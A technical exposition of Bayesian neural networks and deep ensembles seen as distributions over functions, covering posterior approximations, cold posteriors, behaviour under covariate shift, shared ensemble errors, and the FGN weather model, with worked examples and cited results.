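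π₁(w) = f(z | w) · π₀(w) / Σ_v f(z | v) · π₀(v)

where f(z | w) is the probability of the example under the weights w, and v runs over all possible weights.

Learning from n examples together means copying the weight wire n times, attaching the model to each copy, and inverting the resulting diagram. Before normalisation, this multiplies π₀(w) by f(z₁ | w) · … · f(zₙ | w). Updating on one example at a time gives the same product. Kamiya and Welliaveetil check this for two examples in the finite case and leave open which conditions guarantee it in other Markov categories. The wire must be copied because, with a separate weight box for each example, the data would provide no information about the weights used for the next query.

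The line-fitting program of Heunen and colleagues shows how much the copied wire matters for predictions too. The slope and intercept each have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The program then conditions on the values 2.5, 3.8, 4.5, 6.2 and 8.0 at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Bayes' rule gives a slope of 1.34 ± 0.16 and an intercept of 0.96 ± 0.52 (mean ± standard deviation). Their correlation is −0.90, because a steeper line needs a lower intercept to pass near the same points.

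| Quantity | One line for both queries | New line for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Value at x = 10 | 14.4 ± 1.1 | 14.4 ± 1.1 |
| Value at x = 11 | 15.7 ± 1.3 | 15.7 ± 1.3 |
| Rise from x = 10 to x = 11 | 1.34 ± 0.16 | 1.34 ± 1.69 |
| Probability that the value falls | practically 0 | 0.21 |

Kamiya and Welliaveetil's predictive distribution averages the model over the posterior, so it gives the first two rows. The third and fourth rows require copying the posterior's wire to both queries.

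This case can be solved exactly because the line depends linearly on its weights. Culbertson and Sturtz show that a normal prior on the weights of such a model gives a Gaussian process over functions, and that the updated distribution of the weights is also normal. This fails even for the network with one hidden unit, because its output for positive x and b is abx, and the product of two independent normal variables isn't normal.

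Inversion also cannot replace information that the data lack. Suppose networks A and B give every training example the same probability. Those probabilities then cancel from the ratio between the two:

π(A | data) / π(B | data) = π₀(A) / π₀(B)

If A handles fog and B doesn't, a prior of 0.7 to 0.3 stays the same however many clear scenes the training set contains. The 0.7 may be someone's degree of belief or the share of seeds that lead to A. The diagram and calculations are the same in both cases, but a regulator needs to know which one p represents.

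The formula is also undefined when its denominator is zero. Suppose A always detects an obstacle in fog, B never does, and the data contain one detection and one miss. Neither network could have produced both results, so the denominator is zero and any distribution counts as a valid inversion.

Even when the formula applies, it may be infeasible to compute. A network with only 100 weights, each limited to ten values, has 10¹⁰⁰ settings to sum over. With continuous weights, the sum becomes an integral. Predicting from the posterior requires a second integral, which averages the model's output over the weights. Kamiya and Welliaveetil describe this integral as intractable in practice and suggest approximating it.

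## Bayesian neural networks as distributions over maps

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single list of numbers. Bayes' rule combines a prior with the training data to give this distribution, called the posterior. The posterior can serve as the weight box p in a diagram, but someone has to choose the prior, and nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size.

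### From a prior to a prediction

Write f(y | x, w) for the probability that a network with weights w gives output y on input x. The Bayesian treatment has four steps:

1. Choose a prior π₀(w). The usual choice gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance α².
2. Calculate the likelihood L(w), the product of f(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over all training examples.
3. Multiply the two and divide by the total, which gives the posterior π(w) = L(w)π₀(w) / ∫ L(v)π₀(v) dv.
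4. Average over the posterior to predict: f̄(y | x) = ∫ f(y | x, w) π(w) dw.

Step 3 yields a distribution over maps, because each w drawn from π defines one network. Step 4 averages these maps into one. In practice, a program draws S networks w₁, …, w_S and approximates the integral with the mean of their predictions. The same networks can give joint predictions for several inputs if the program multiplies each network's probabilities across those inputs before averaging over the networks.

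A product that stores the S networks but reports only their average still computes a single function. Suppose 70 percent of the stored networks detect obstacles in fog and the other 30 percent always miss them. The product then reports 0.7 for every picture of an obstacle in fog, and a controller that receives only this number cannot determine that the same networks fail on every picture.

Ordinary training fits into the same scheme. With the normal prior, the negative logarithm of L(w)π₀(w) is, apart from a constant,

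−Σᵢ log f(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + Σⱼ wⱼ²/(2α²)

The first sum is a standard training loss, and the second is a common penalty on large weights. Training with this penalty therefore searches for the most probable w, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe this training as Bayesian inference with all the probability on one point.

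They argue that averaging over weight settings helps most when the data underspecify the network. Many settings then fit the data well but compute different functions, and choosing one ignores the rest. On this view, the posterior describes which functions remain plausible given the data.

But the data determine only part of the posterior. If two networks agree on the probability of every training label, their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior. A function that the architecture cannot compute has probability zero whatever the data. The posterior therefore describes which of the functions the modeller allowed remain plausible given the data, and their probabilities depend partly on the modeller's choice of prior.

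### Three approximations

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which probable settings lie in the valleys. The program gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the steps. It needs only the product L(w)π₀(w), so it doesn't have to calculate the integral in step 3. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. But a finite run may miss a region that holds much of the probability, and no test can rule this out. Samplers that need less computation estimate the slope from small batches of examples and skip the accept-or-reject step, which distorts the distribution.

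Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The common "mean-field" version gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, so it loses all correlations between weights. In the line-fitting example, the slope and intercept had a correlation of −0.90. Replacing their posterior with the best independent one changes the standard deviations as follows:

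| Quantity | Exact posterior | Independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Intercept | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Height of the line at x = 3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Height of the line at x = 10 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

The distribution over each weight becomes too narrow, which makes the prediction at x = 10 too narrow. The prediction at x = 3, in the middle of the data, becomes too wide because errors in the slope and the intercept no longer cancel. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies this second effect.

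The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution to the curvature of the loss at the MAP estimate. It leaves out other low-loss regions and fits curved ones poorly. For example, the network a · max(0, bx) computes the same function whenever a and b are positive and ab = 2, so its good settings lie along a curve. A normal distribution centred on a = b = 1.41 spreads along a straight line. Raising a by 1 along that line lowers b by 1, which gives a = 2.41 and b = 0.41, whose product is about 1 rather than 2.

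### Sixty million epochs of sampling

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU processors to find out what the posterior of a practical network looks like (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021). Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set. They kept 240 samples from each of three chains. This took as much computing as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, enough to train 300,000 networks for 200 epochs each.

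The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths.

| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Same label as HMC, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Small-batch sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
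| One ordinarily trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

The 94.0 percent for HMC is the agreement between one chain and the other two combined, so they disagreed on 6 percent of images. Some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains, but the predictions were more consistent. On a standard test, 91 percent of the predicted probabilities showed little difference between chains.

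HMC leads the single network on normal images partly because the researchers did not use data augmentation. They left it out because randomly altered training images have no clear place in the likelihood. A similar network that others trained in the ordinary way with augmentation reached 92.2 percent.

The agreement figures compare the methods one image at a time, so they measure agreement only on the averaged map, not on the joint predictions. An average can hide sampled networks that are confident but contradict each other. On some test images, the HMC samples switched between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and near 0, which could average to 0.5.

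HMC's poor result on corrupted images surprised the researchers, because people often recommend Bayesian methods for unfamiliar data. On the most strongly pixelated images, HMC classified 44 percent correctly and the MAP network 69 percent, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on normal images.

### An input that is always zero

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces much of the problem to weights that the training data don't constrain. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is always zero.

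Take a hidden unit that computes max(0, u + vz), where z is such an input, v is its weight and u is the contribution of everything else. During training vz is always zero, so the likelihood depends only on the other weights, r. If the prior treats v as independent of r, then

π(v, r) ∝ L(r) · π₀(r) · π₀(v)

The posterior of v therefore equals its prior. If the prior is N(0, 1) and z = 3 in a new image, vz adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. In the MAP objective, v appears only in the penalty v²/2, which is smallest at v = 0, so z has no effect on the MAP network's output.

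In a linear model, this noise would leave the average prediction unchanged, because the mean of u + 3v is u. The max function prevents the noise from cancelling. If u = 1, the unit's output averages 1.76 over the sampled networks instead of 1, and it is zero in 37 percent of them. The noise also grows with the number of such inputs. If 100 of them take the value 3, its standard deviation is 3 × √100 = 30.

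An input doesn't have to be zero for this to happen. Suppose that two pixels x₁ and x₂ always have the same brightness in training. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

The second term is always zero in training, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior, much as x − y kept its starting value when a program solved x + y = 10. With N(0, 1) priors, this term adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.1 when the pixels in a new image differ by 3. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the prior persists in the same way for any fixed linear relation between the training inputs. Networks that scan an image with a small filter have the same weakness when the relation holds within every patch the filter covers.

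Experiments support this explanation. The researchers added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, and the Bayesian average lost far more accuracy than the MAP network. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. Very small training sets have a similar effect, because they leave more directions untested. With 50 training images, the MAP network scored 66.4 percent and the Bayesian average 53.4 percent, but with 1,000 images both scored about 90 percent.

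Some methods that need less computation avoid the problem because they stay close to MAP estimates, in which weights that the training data don't constrain are zero. An average of retrained networks can be more robust than HMC for the same reason. This protection comes mainly from the penalty on the weights, because without it training leaves an unconstrained weight at its random initial value.

### A failure or a correct report of ignorance

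The Bayesian answer is defensible because the data contain no information about v, and the posterior reflects this. Setting v to zero is also an assumption, and sometimes a dangerous one. Suppose a controller has an input for a warning light that never came on during training. When the light comes on, the MAP network's output and confidence stay the same. The sampled networks would probably give different outputs, which could alert an engineer.

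Izmailov and colleagues reply that a good account of uncertainty should not leave the label very uncertain when an image is still clearly recognisable. The weak point in the defence is the prior. The posterior is calculated correctly from it, but independent N(0, 1) priors imply that a bright corner pixel is as likely to affect the answer as a bright central one, which hardly anyone believes about digits.

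If the extra errors reflected uncertainty, the network's confidence should fall along with its accuracy. In the smaller CIFAR-10 network that the researchers examined, the Bayesian probabilities were on average better than the MAP network's on corrupted images. But they were worse on the most severe pixelation and on one type of noise, both in calibration and in the probability given to the correct label, so uncertainty doesn't account for all the errors.

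Averaging does help with some shifts. In another experiment, ten pixels in each training digit revealed the label, but the test images lacked this clue. A filter-type MAP network scored 49 percent on the test images and the Bayesian average scored 64 percent, perhaps because the sampled networks relied on the clue to different degrees.

To fix this, the researchers propose a new prior for the first layer, N(0, aΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, a sets the scale and ε is a small constant. A weight on an always-zero input then has variance ε. If ε is 0.0001, a new value of 3 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 3. This prior improved accuracy on most corruptions, but the Bayesian network still did worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with changed contrast. On the digits with the misleading clue, the prior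 lowered a simpler network's accuracy from 90.8 to 87.0 percent, because it allowed large weights on the ten pixels, whose values varied widely in the training data.

The new prior assumes that whatever did not vary in training does not matter. This assumption is reasonable for corner pixels but wrong for the warning light, and the training data is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Priors chosen for convenience

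Few modellers have beliefs about a particular weight. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that individual weights have no interpretable effect, which rules out designing informative priors for them. Modellers instead use independent normal priors for simplicity.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, checked what such a prior implies about functions. They drew weights for a 20-layer image classifier from N(0, 1) and ran the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 images. Each network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. The prior therefore gives nearly all its probability to classifiers that hardly distinguish between images of different classes.

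The data can correct a poor prior. In their HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior's variance over a wide range, and the Bayesian networks beat the ordinarily trained one at every value. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to be labeled positive or negative, priors of three different shapes gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent. The researchers conclude, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued, that the architecture affects which functions are probable more than the prior on the weights does.

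These tests used held-out data, where the training examples constrain the predictions. A weight that the training examples don't constrain keeps its prior distribution, so the choice of prior matters most on inputs unlike the training data. Two priors with equal held-out scores can therefore give very different probabilities that a network detects obstacles in fog.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, propose a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs, and increases uncertainty far from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates under shift. But the weight distribution then changes with the inputs the system receives, so an engineer can't write down one distribution over maps before deployment.

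### The cold-posterior dispute

Wenzel and colleagues also questioned whether the exact posterior is worth computing. They raised it to a power:

π_T(w) ∝ (L(w) · π₀(w))^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature sharpens both the prior and the effect of the data, as if each training example had occurred 1/T times. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, while "cold" posteriors, with T below 1, predicted better. The best temperatures on IMDB were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many earlier papers had used similar adjustments, two of them unintentionally.

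The result matters for proofs because Bayes' rule justifies only T = 1. If an engineer tunes T on held-out data, the tuning changes the probability that a sampled network has a given property.

Wenzel and colleagues first looked for a fault in their sampler. It passed their diagnostic tests and agreed with HMC on small networks, so they suspected the prior. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue instead that common priors overestimate the randomness in the labels. People labelled CIFAR-10 carefully, so labelling the same photographs again would add little information, and a cold posterior may better reflect this confidence in the labels.

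Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared on CIFAR-10. With augmentation, the network trains on several versions of each photograph, so counting each photograph once may understate the evidence.

Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. Izmailov and colleagues tested the same type of network on IMDB with HMC, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy. But the two groups used different samplers and different priors, with variances of 1 and 1/40, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the cause.

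Later work has not settled on a single explanation for the effect. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a finding that the effect persists in some architectures without data augmentation, and another account that attributes it to models that underfit the data. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures improved programs that learn simple video games by trial and error. It also cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature stops affecting predictions when there is enough data. The evidence suggests that cooling compensates for several kinds of mismatch between the model and the data, and that some well-specified models don't need it.

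Cooling also reduces the noise from inputs that were always zero in training. Raising the N(0, 1) prior to the power 1/T gives N(0, T), so at T = 0.01 an input of 3 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3. Sharpening only the likelihood leaves the noise at 3. In practice, cooling to T = 0.01 improved performance under some kinds of noise but worsened it under other corruptions, and on MNIST it brought no significant improvement on average.

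### Larger networks and language models

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that sampling has become practical. Recent methods first train several networks in the ordinary way and then start a sampling chain from each. Sampling takes about as long as the training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. In the studies they cite of image networks with 11 million to 73 million weights, sampling matched or beat methods based on ordinary training.

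The chains that use less compute explore only the region around their starting points. If each chain contributes the same number of samples and none moves far, the share of samples in a region mostly reflects how often training ends there, rather than the region's posterior probability. A regulator who reads this share as a Bayesian probability may be mistaking an effect of the random seed for one.

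Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee that a chain has converged in a large network, but they defend sampling as a better approximation than the alternatives. However, a good score on held-out predictions cannot confirm the probabilities of behaviours that the held-out data don't test.

Their one example with a large language model is Llama 3, in which the researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights. Sampling improved the detection of off-distribution inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it also raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. Sommer and Rügamer say the benefits for open-ended writing are still unclear, since a text can have many reasonable continuations even when there is no uncertainty about the weights. They expect more benefit in tasks with definite answers, such as sorting medical cases.

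Sampling only some of a model's weights also saves storage. At two bytes per weight, 100 complete copies of an 8-billion-weight model take 1.6 terabytes, while 100 versions of 218 million of those weights take 44 gigabytes, plus one copy of the remaining weights. Running the model is a bigger problem than storing it, because every stored network has to process every input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running a single network.

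In early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised industrial use of Bayesian neural networks. Sommer and Rügamer still describe the adoption of sampling as limited, and want researchers to develop ways of compressing many samples into a few. They note that predicting an average requires fewer samples than estimating the probability of a rare outcome, and may require different ones. A compressed set that preserves the average predictions could therefore leave out, for example, the one network in a hundred that fails in fog.

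## Deep ensembles as distributions over maps

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained with the same pipeline but different random seeds. It requires no prior over weights and no special sampler. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, and recommended five networks as a default.

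### Training the networks and combining them

Each network returns a probability distribution over outputs, and training uses a loss that is lowest on average when those probabilities are correct. Every network trains on the whole dataset. An older method, bagging, trains each network on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a dataset of size N. The chance that a particular example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37 percent, so each network misses more than a third of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random initial weights and data order were enough to make the networks differ.

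To predict, they give the M networks equal weight:

f̄(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ_m f(y | x, w_m)

A program that averages the outputs of the M networks computes the ensemble's averaged map. If the program instead picks one network at random and uses it for a whole series of queries, the same networks define a distribution over maps, with probability 1/M on each.

For numerical outputs, network m returns a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture of these predictions with one normal distribution:

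μ* = (1/M) · Σ_m μ_m

σ*² = (1/M) · Σ_m (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ*²

The replacement has the right mean and variance but can have the wrong shape. For the marker in the ten-step example, it would peak at a movement of 0, which no network predicts.

Averaging improves some scores for a purely arithmetic reason. Suppose network m gives an event probability p_m, the average is p̄, and t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Then

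(p̄ − t)² = (1/M) · Σ_m (p_m − t)² − (1/M) · Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

If four networks give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.2, their mean squared error is 0.136, but the squared error of their averaged prediction is 0.058. The averaged prediction's error is never higher than the networks' mean error, and the improvement is largest where the networks disagree most. This is true of any collection of predictions, so a good score does not show that the networks are samples from a particular distribution.

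### What the networks are samples of

If someone draws the seeds at random and discards no runs, the networks are independent samples from the pipeline's weight distribution, P(w | S). The share of them that detect obstacles in fog is then an unbiased estimate of the probability that the next network will detect them. A regulator approving a pipeline wants to know this probability, although five networks give only a rough estimate. All the networks train on the same dataset S, so the differences between them don't show how much the result would change with a fresh dataset from the same source.

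An ensemble and the near-optimal set can contain different functions. A failed run stays in the ensemble unless validation rejects it, but its error is too high for the near-optimal set. A function that training reaches once in a thousand runs belongs to the near-optimal set if its error is low enough, but an ensemble of five networks will rarely include it.

Pipeline design also affects how much the networks vary. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks to predict outcomes such as credit risk, changing only the initial weights. They left out dropout and penalties on large weights because these might have made the networks more alike. They found that explanations from two ensembles agreed more closely than those from two single networks. Averages over many networks approach the same map, so a manufacturer who ships the average gets a component that changes less when the whole ensemble is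 retrained. If an output has standard deviation s between networks, the average of M networks has standard deviation s/√M.

### Why separate starts find different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared separate training runs with ways of getting several networks that need less computation. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and saved copies during each run. They also made variants of a finished network by moving its weights in random directions, applying dropout, or sampling from normal distributions fitted to its weights near the end of training.

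The copies and variants from one run gave similar labels, even when their weights were far apart. Networks from different starts disagreed much more. The researchers also gave the networks photographs of house numbers, for which none of the ten CIFAR-10 labels is correct, and measured how far each network's probabilities were from the group's average:

| Source of the networks | Divergence between predictions |
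|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues conclude that training from separate starts leads to different regions of low loss, while methods such as variational inference usually explore only one. They also tested a sampler that periodically raises its learning rate to move from one region to another. The networks it produced were more alike than those trained from separate starts.

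Researchers can connect the regions with curved paths along which the loss stays low, although it rises along a straight line between two trained networks. Networks on such a path have nearly the same accuracy as the networks at its ends but compute different functions. The Rashomon set therefore contains many functions that an ensemble never samples.

Fort and colleagues found that initial weights contributed more to the differences than data order did. This seems to conflict with Summers and Dinneen's result that either source alone produces nearly the full effect. Training length may explain the discrepancy, since Jordan found that small early changes had less effect in short runs, and Fort and colleagues trained some of their networks for 40 epochs or fewer.

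### Predictions under shift

An ensemble's different functions are useful only if their average predicts well. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, dropout, variational inference and other methods. They trained the networks on ordinary data, then gradually changed the test inputs. They rotated handwritten digits, corrupted photographs in 16 ways, tested a text classifier on unfamiliar topics, and randomly replaced categories in data about online advertisements.

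On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ensembles were the most accurate method under shift, and their confidence matched their accuracy best when the shift was large. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. On the digits, however, variational inference gave the best probabilities under strong shift, although it had the lowest accuracy on the normal test. On the advertisements, dropout overtook the ensemble on one score once more than 60 percent of the categories were random.

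Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. Good calibration on held-out data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence using held-out data, worked well on unshifted test data but lost its advantage as the shift grew. On the shifted advertisements, it did worse than no adjustment.

All the scores are computed one input at a time, so these results support the ensemble's averaged map but provide little evidence about joint predictions. In Osband and colleagues' tests, a standard ensemble was barely better than a single network at predicting ten outputs together.

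An ensemble of M networks also takes M times the computation, memory and storage of one (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues ask whether ensembles are needed. One possible alternative is to spend the same resources on a single larger network. Ovadia and colleagues tried a limited version of this by doubling the number of filters in their image networks. Under medium and strong shift, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights in a typical layer, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many, so the test leaves open whether a still larger network would match the ensemble.

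Even if it did, the larger network would replace only the ensemble's average. It would be one function from a new pipeline, and someone would have to repeat the training to learn how much networks from that pipeline vary.

### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

An engineer who treats an ensemble as a posterior could read "four of the five networks detect obstacles in fog" as an 80 percent degree of belief based on the data and a prior. Whether this reading is legitimate depends partly on what "Bayesian" means.

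*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) defines a Bayesian method by its averaging over weights, rather than by the prior or Bayes' rule. By that definition, ensembles are approximately Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov defend the same view without claiming that the networks are posterior samples. They argue that an accurate average prediction doesn't require posterior samples, or even a faithful approximation to the posterior.

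For example, if a weight w has a standard normal distribution, the average of w² is 1. The two points +1 and −1 also give an average of exactly 1, even though they aren't a random sample. But they put the probability that w exceeds 2 at zero, when it is actually about 2.3 percent. Similarly, a few well-placed networks could give a good average prediction but a bad estimate of how often a network has some rare fault. Wilson and Izmailov's argument therefore supports using an ensemble as an averaged map, but not treating the share of members with some property as the posterior probability of that property.

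Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out what those shares are. They consider gradient descent with very small steps and a loss with separate local minima m₁, m₂ and so on. Let Θᵢ be the set of starting points from which training ends at mᵢ, and let Q₀ be the distribution of initial weights. After long training,

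P(network ends at mᵢ) = Q₀(Θᵢ)

The probability that training ends at a given minimum thus depends on how often it starts in that minimum's basin of attraction, not on the loss at the minimum.

Suppose a network has one weight, its loss has two valleys of the same shape, and training ends in the left valley whenever the initial weight is below 0.5. The left valley then gets 69 percent of the networks if initial weights are drawn from N(0, 1), but 31 percent if they are drawn from N(1, 1). If the prior is flat and the total negative log-likelihood is lower by 5 in the left valley, that valley has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the posterior probability of the right one, or 99.3 percent of the total, for either starting distribution.

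Wild and colleagues conclude that a standard ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Their theorem treats good solutions as separate points, whereas in practical training they usually form continuous families. They note that the ensemble still depends on the initial distribution in that case.

Changing the training rule can bring an ensemble closer to a posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all the networks together and make them repel each other. If π is the posterior and ρ is the current distribution of the networks' weights, each network moves in the direction

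∇ log π(w) − ∇ log ρ(w)

Ordinary training with a penalty for the prior uses only the first term. For a posterior N(0, 1), that term is −w, which pulls every network's weight toward 0. If the networks' weights currently follow N(0, s²), the second term adds a push of w/s² away from 0. The two forces balance when s = 1, so the weights spread out until their distribution matches the posterior.

The program has to estimate ρ from the networks themselves, and D'Angelo and Fortuin's guarantee of reaching the posterior applies only as the number of networks goes to infinity. Repelling the weights can also be wasteful, because two networks may differ only in the order of their hidden units and so compute the same function. They therefore also tried repelling the networks' outputs on batches of training inputs. This keeps the functions apart on familiar inputs, but doesn't ensure that they differ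 in fog.

Another approach, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* attributes to Pearce and colleagues, draws a separate list of weights from the prior for each network and penalises distance from that list instead of from zero. A weight that the data don't constrain then stays at its random target, so its distribution across networks matches the prior, as it would in a posterior. These "anchored" ensembles would also have the noise from inputs that were always zero in training.

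Experiments with a few networks can hardly settle the question. Wild and colleagues compared standard ensembles with two variants that add random noise to training, one of which also uses repulsion between networks. None of the three was consistently best across eight datasets. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 networks, 16 of the networks were alone in their minimum, and the networks ended up in the same places under all three methods. Noise and repulsion have little effect when each network stays near its own minimum.

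*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) continues the argument by defending a version of the Bayesian reading in which the data also help determine the prior. For a regulator who wants to know what a pipeline will return next month, however, the right sample is the plain ensemble rather than a posterior, which would answer a different question. The share of seeds that produce a function is misleading only when someone uses it as the probability that the function is correct.

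### Errors that averaging leaves in place

All the networks in an ensemble have the same architecture, training data and optimiser, so they can share a mistake. For a numerical output, write network m's prediction as

f_m(x) = truth + b(x) + e_m(x)

Here b is the average error over all seeds, and e_m is what the particular seed adds, with variance v. Over repeated training, the expected squared error of an M-network average is

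b(x)² + v(x)/M

The disagreement between the networks estimates v and contains no information about b. If b is 3 and v is 1, five networks differ from one another by about 1, but their average is typically wrong by about 3, and training a hundred more would barely change either number.

McCoy and colleagues' networks shared such an error on passive sentences, and Khanzadeh and colleagues' networks shared one when they relied on colour. In either case, the members of an ensemble would give the same wrong answer. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most of the methods they tested gave very confident predictions when networks trained on digits were shown images of something else.

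Disagreement between networks trained with different seeds is more informative than agreement, which shows only that changing the seed did not change the answer. If two networks disagree about whether the road is blocked, for example, a controller can slow the vehicle down.

Engineers can look for shared errors by varying more than the seed. D'Angelo and Fortuin mention ensembles whose networks have different training settings. Such an ensemble may reveal a fault that depends on those settings, but its networks are no longer samples from one pipeline, and it can still miss faults that come from the data.

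This problem may become more serious in large networks. D'Angelo and Fortuin cite work by Geiger and colleagues in which the test error of an ensemble approached that of a single network as the number of parameters grew. They suggest that larger networks are less sensitive to their starting points because they are less likely to get stuck in a local minimum. A very wide layer also adds up many random contributions. If a network's output is the average of N independent contributions, its standard deviation between seeds falls as 1/√N, so going from 100 units to 10,000 makes the standard deviation ten times smaller.

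Trained networks may not be close to this limit. In D'Amour and colleagues' simplified model, the errors of different networks stayed nearly unrelated over a wide range of sizes. But if the networks do converge, v goes to zero, and so does the ensemble's estimate of its uncertainty, whatever the value of b. Like the program that always solves x + y = 10 from the same starting point, the pipeline would return one answer even if others fit the data equally well.

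### A weather model with two kinds of random weights

FGN, the Google DeepMind weather model that Alet and colleagues describe, keeps one of its four networks throughout each forecast and makes new random changes to that network's weights at every step. Each network has about 180 million parameters. Training network j produces a central list of weights θ_j and a matrix Δ_j. At step t, the program draws a vector ε_t of 32 independent standard normal numbers and uses the weights

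w_t = θ_j + Δ_j · ε_t

Let X_t be the weather at step t and p_j the stochastic map that network j defines once the program has averaged over ε. Each step depends on the two states before it, so the two possible treatments of the four networks are

network kept: (1/4) · Σ_j Π_t p_j(X_t | X_{t−1}, X_{t−2})

network redrawn: Π_t (1/4) · Σ_j p_j(X_t | X_{t−1}, X_{t−2})

FGN uses the first formula, so it is a distribution over four stochastic maps.

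The program makes exactly 14 of the 56 forecasts with each network rather than choosing j at random, so the number of forecasts per network doesn't vary by chance. But forecasts from the same network share that network's errors, so they aren't independent. Alet and colleagues therefore avoided versions of their scores that assume independence.

This dependence limits what extra forecasts can achieve. Suppose that, for some quantity, the networks' averages have variance V_net across training runs, and that forecasts from one network have variance V_noise. The mean of the 56 forecasts then has variance

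V_net/4 + V_noise/56

If both variances are 1, this comes to 0.27. Making ten times as many forecasts with the same four networks reduces it only to 0.25, while training four more networks and making seven forecasts with each of the eight reduces it to 0.14.

Alet and colleagues compared several versions of FGN with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, using a score for the forecast probabilities at each location:

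| Version of FGN | Average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| One smaller network, trained on single steps | 2.7% |
| The same, also trained on sequences of up to eight steps | 4.0% |
| Four larger networks, also trained on sequences | 6.5% |

The last version also uses six-hour steps instead of twelve-hour ones, so the table doesn't show how much of the final gain comes from having four networks. It also doesn't show whether keeping one network throughout a forecast helps.

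FGN also has an error that probably comes from the shared architecture. Some of its humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh of points on which the networks do their calculations. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may constrain the forecasts too tightly. All four networks use the same kind of mesh and each take 32 random numbers, so their agreement on such a pattern would not be evidence that it is real.

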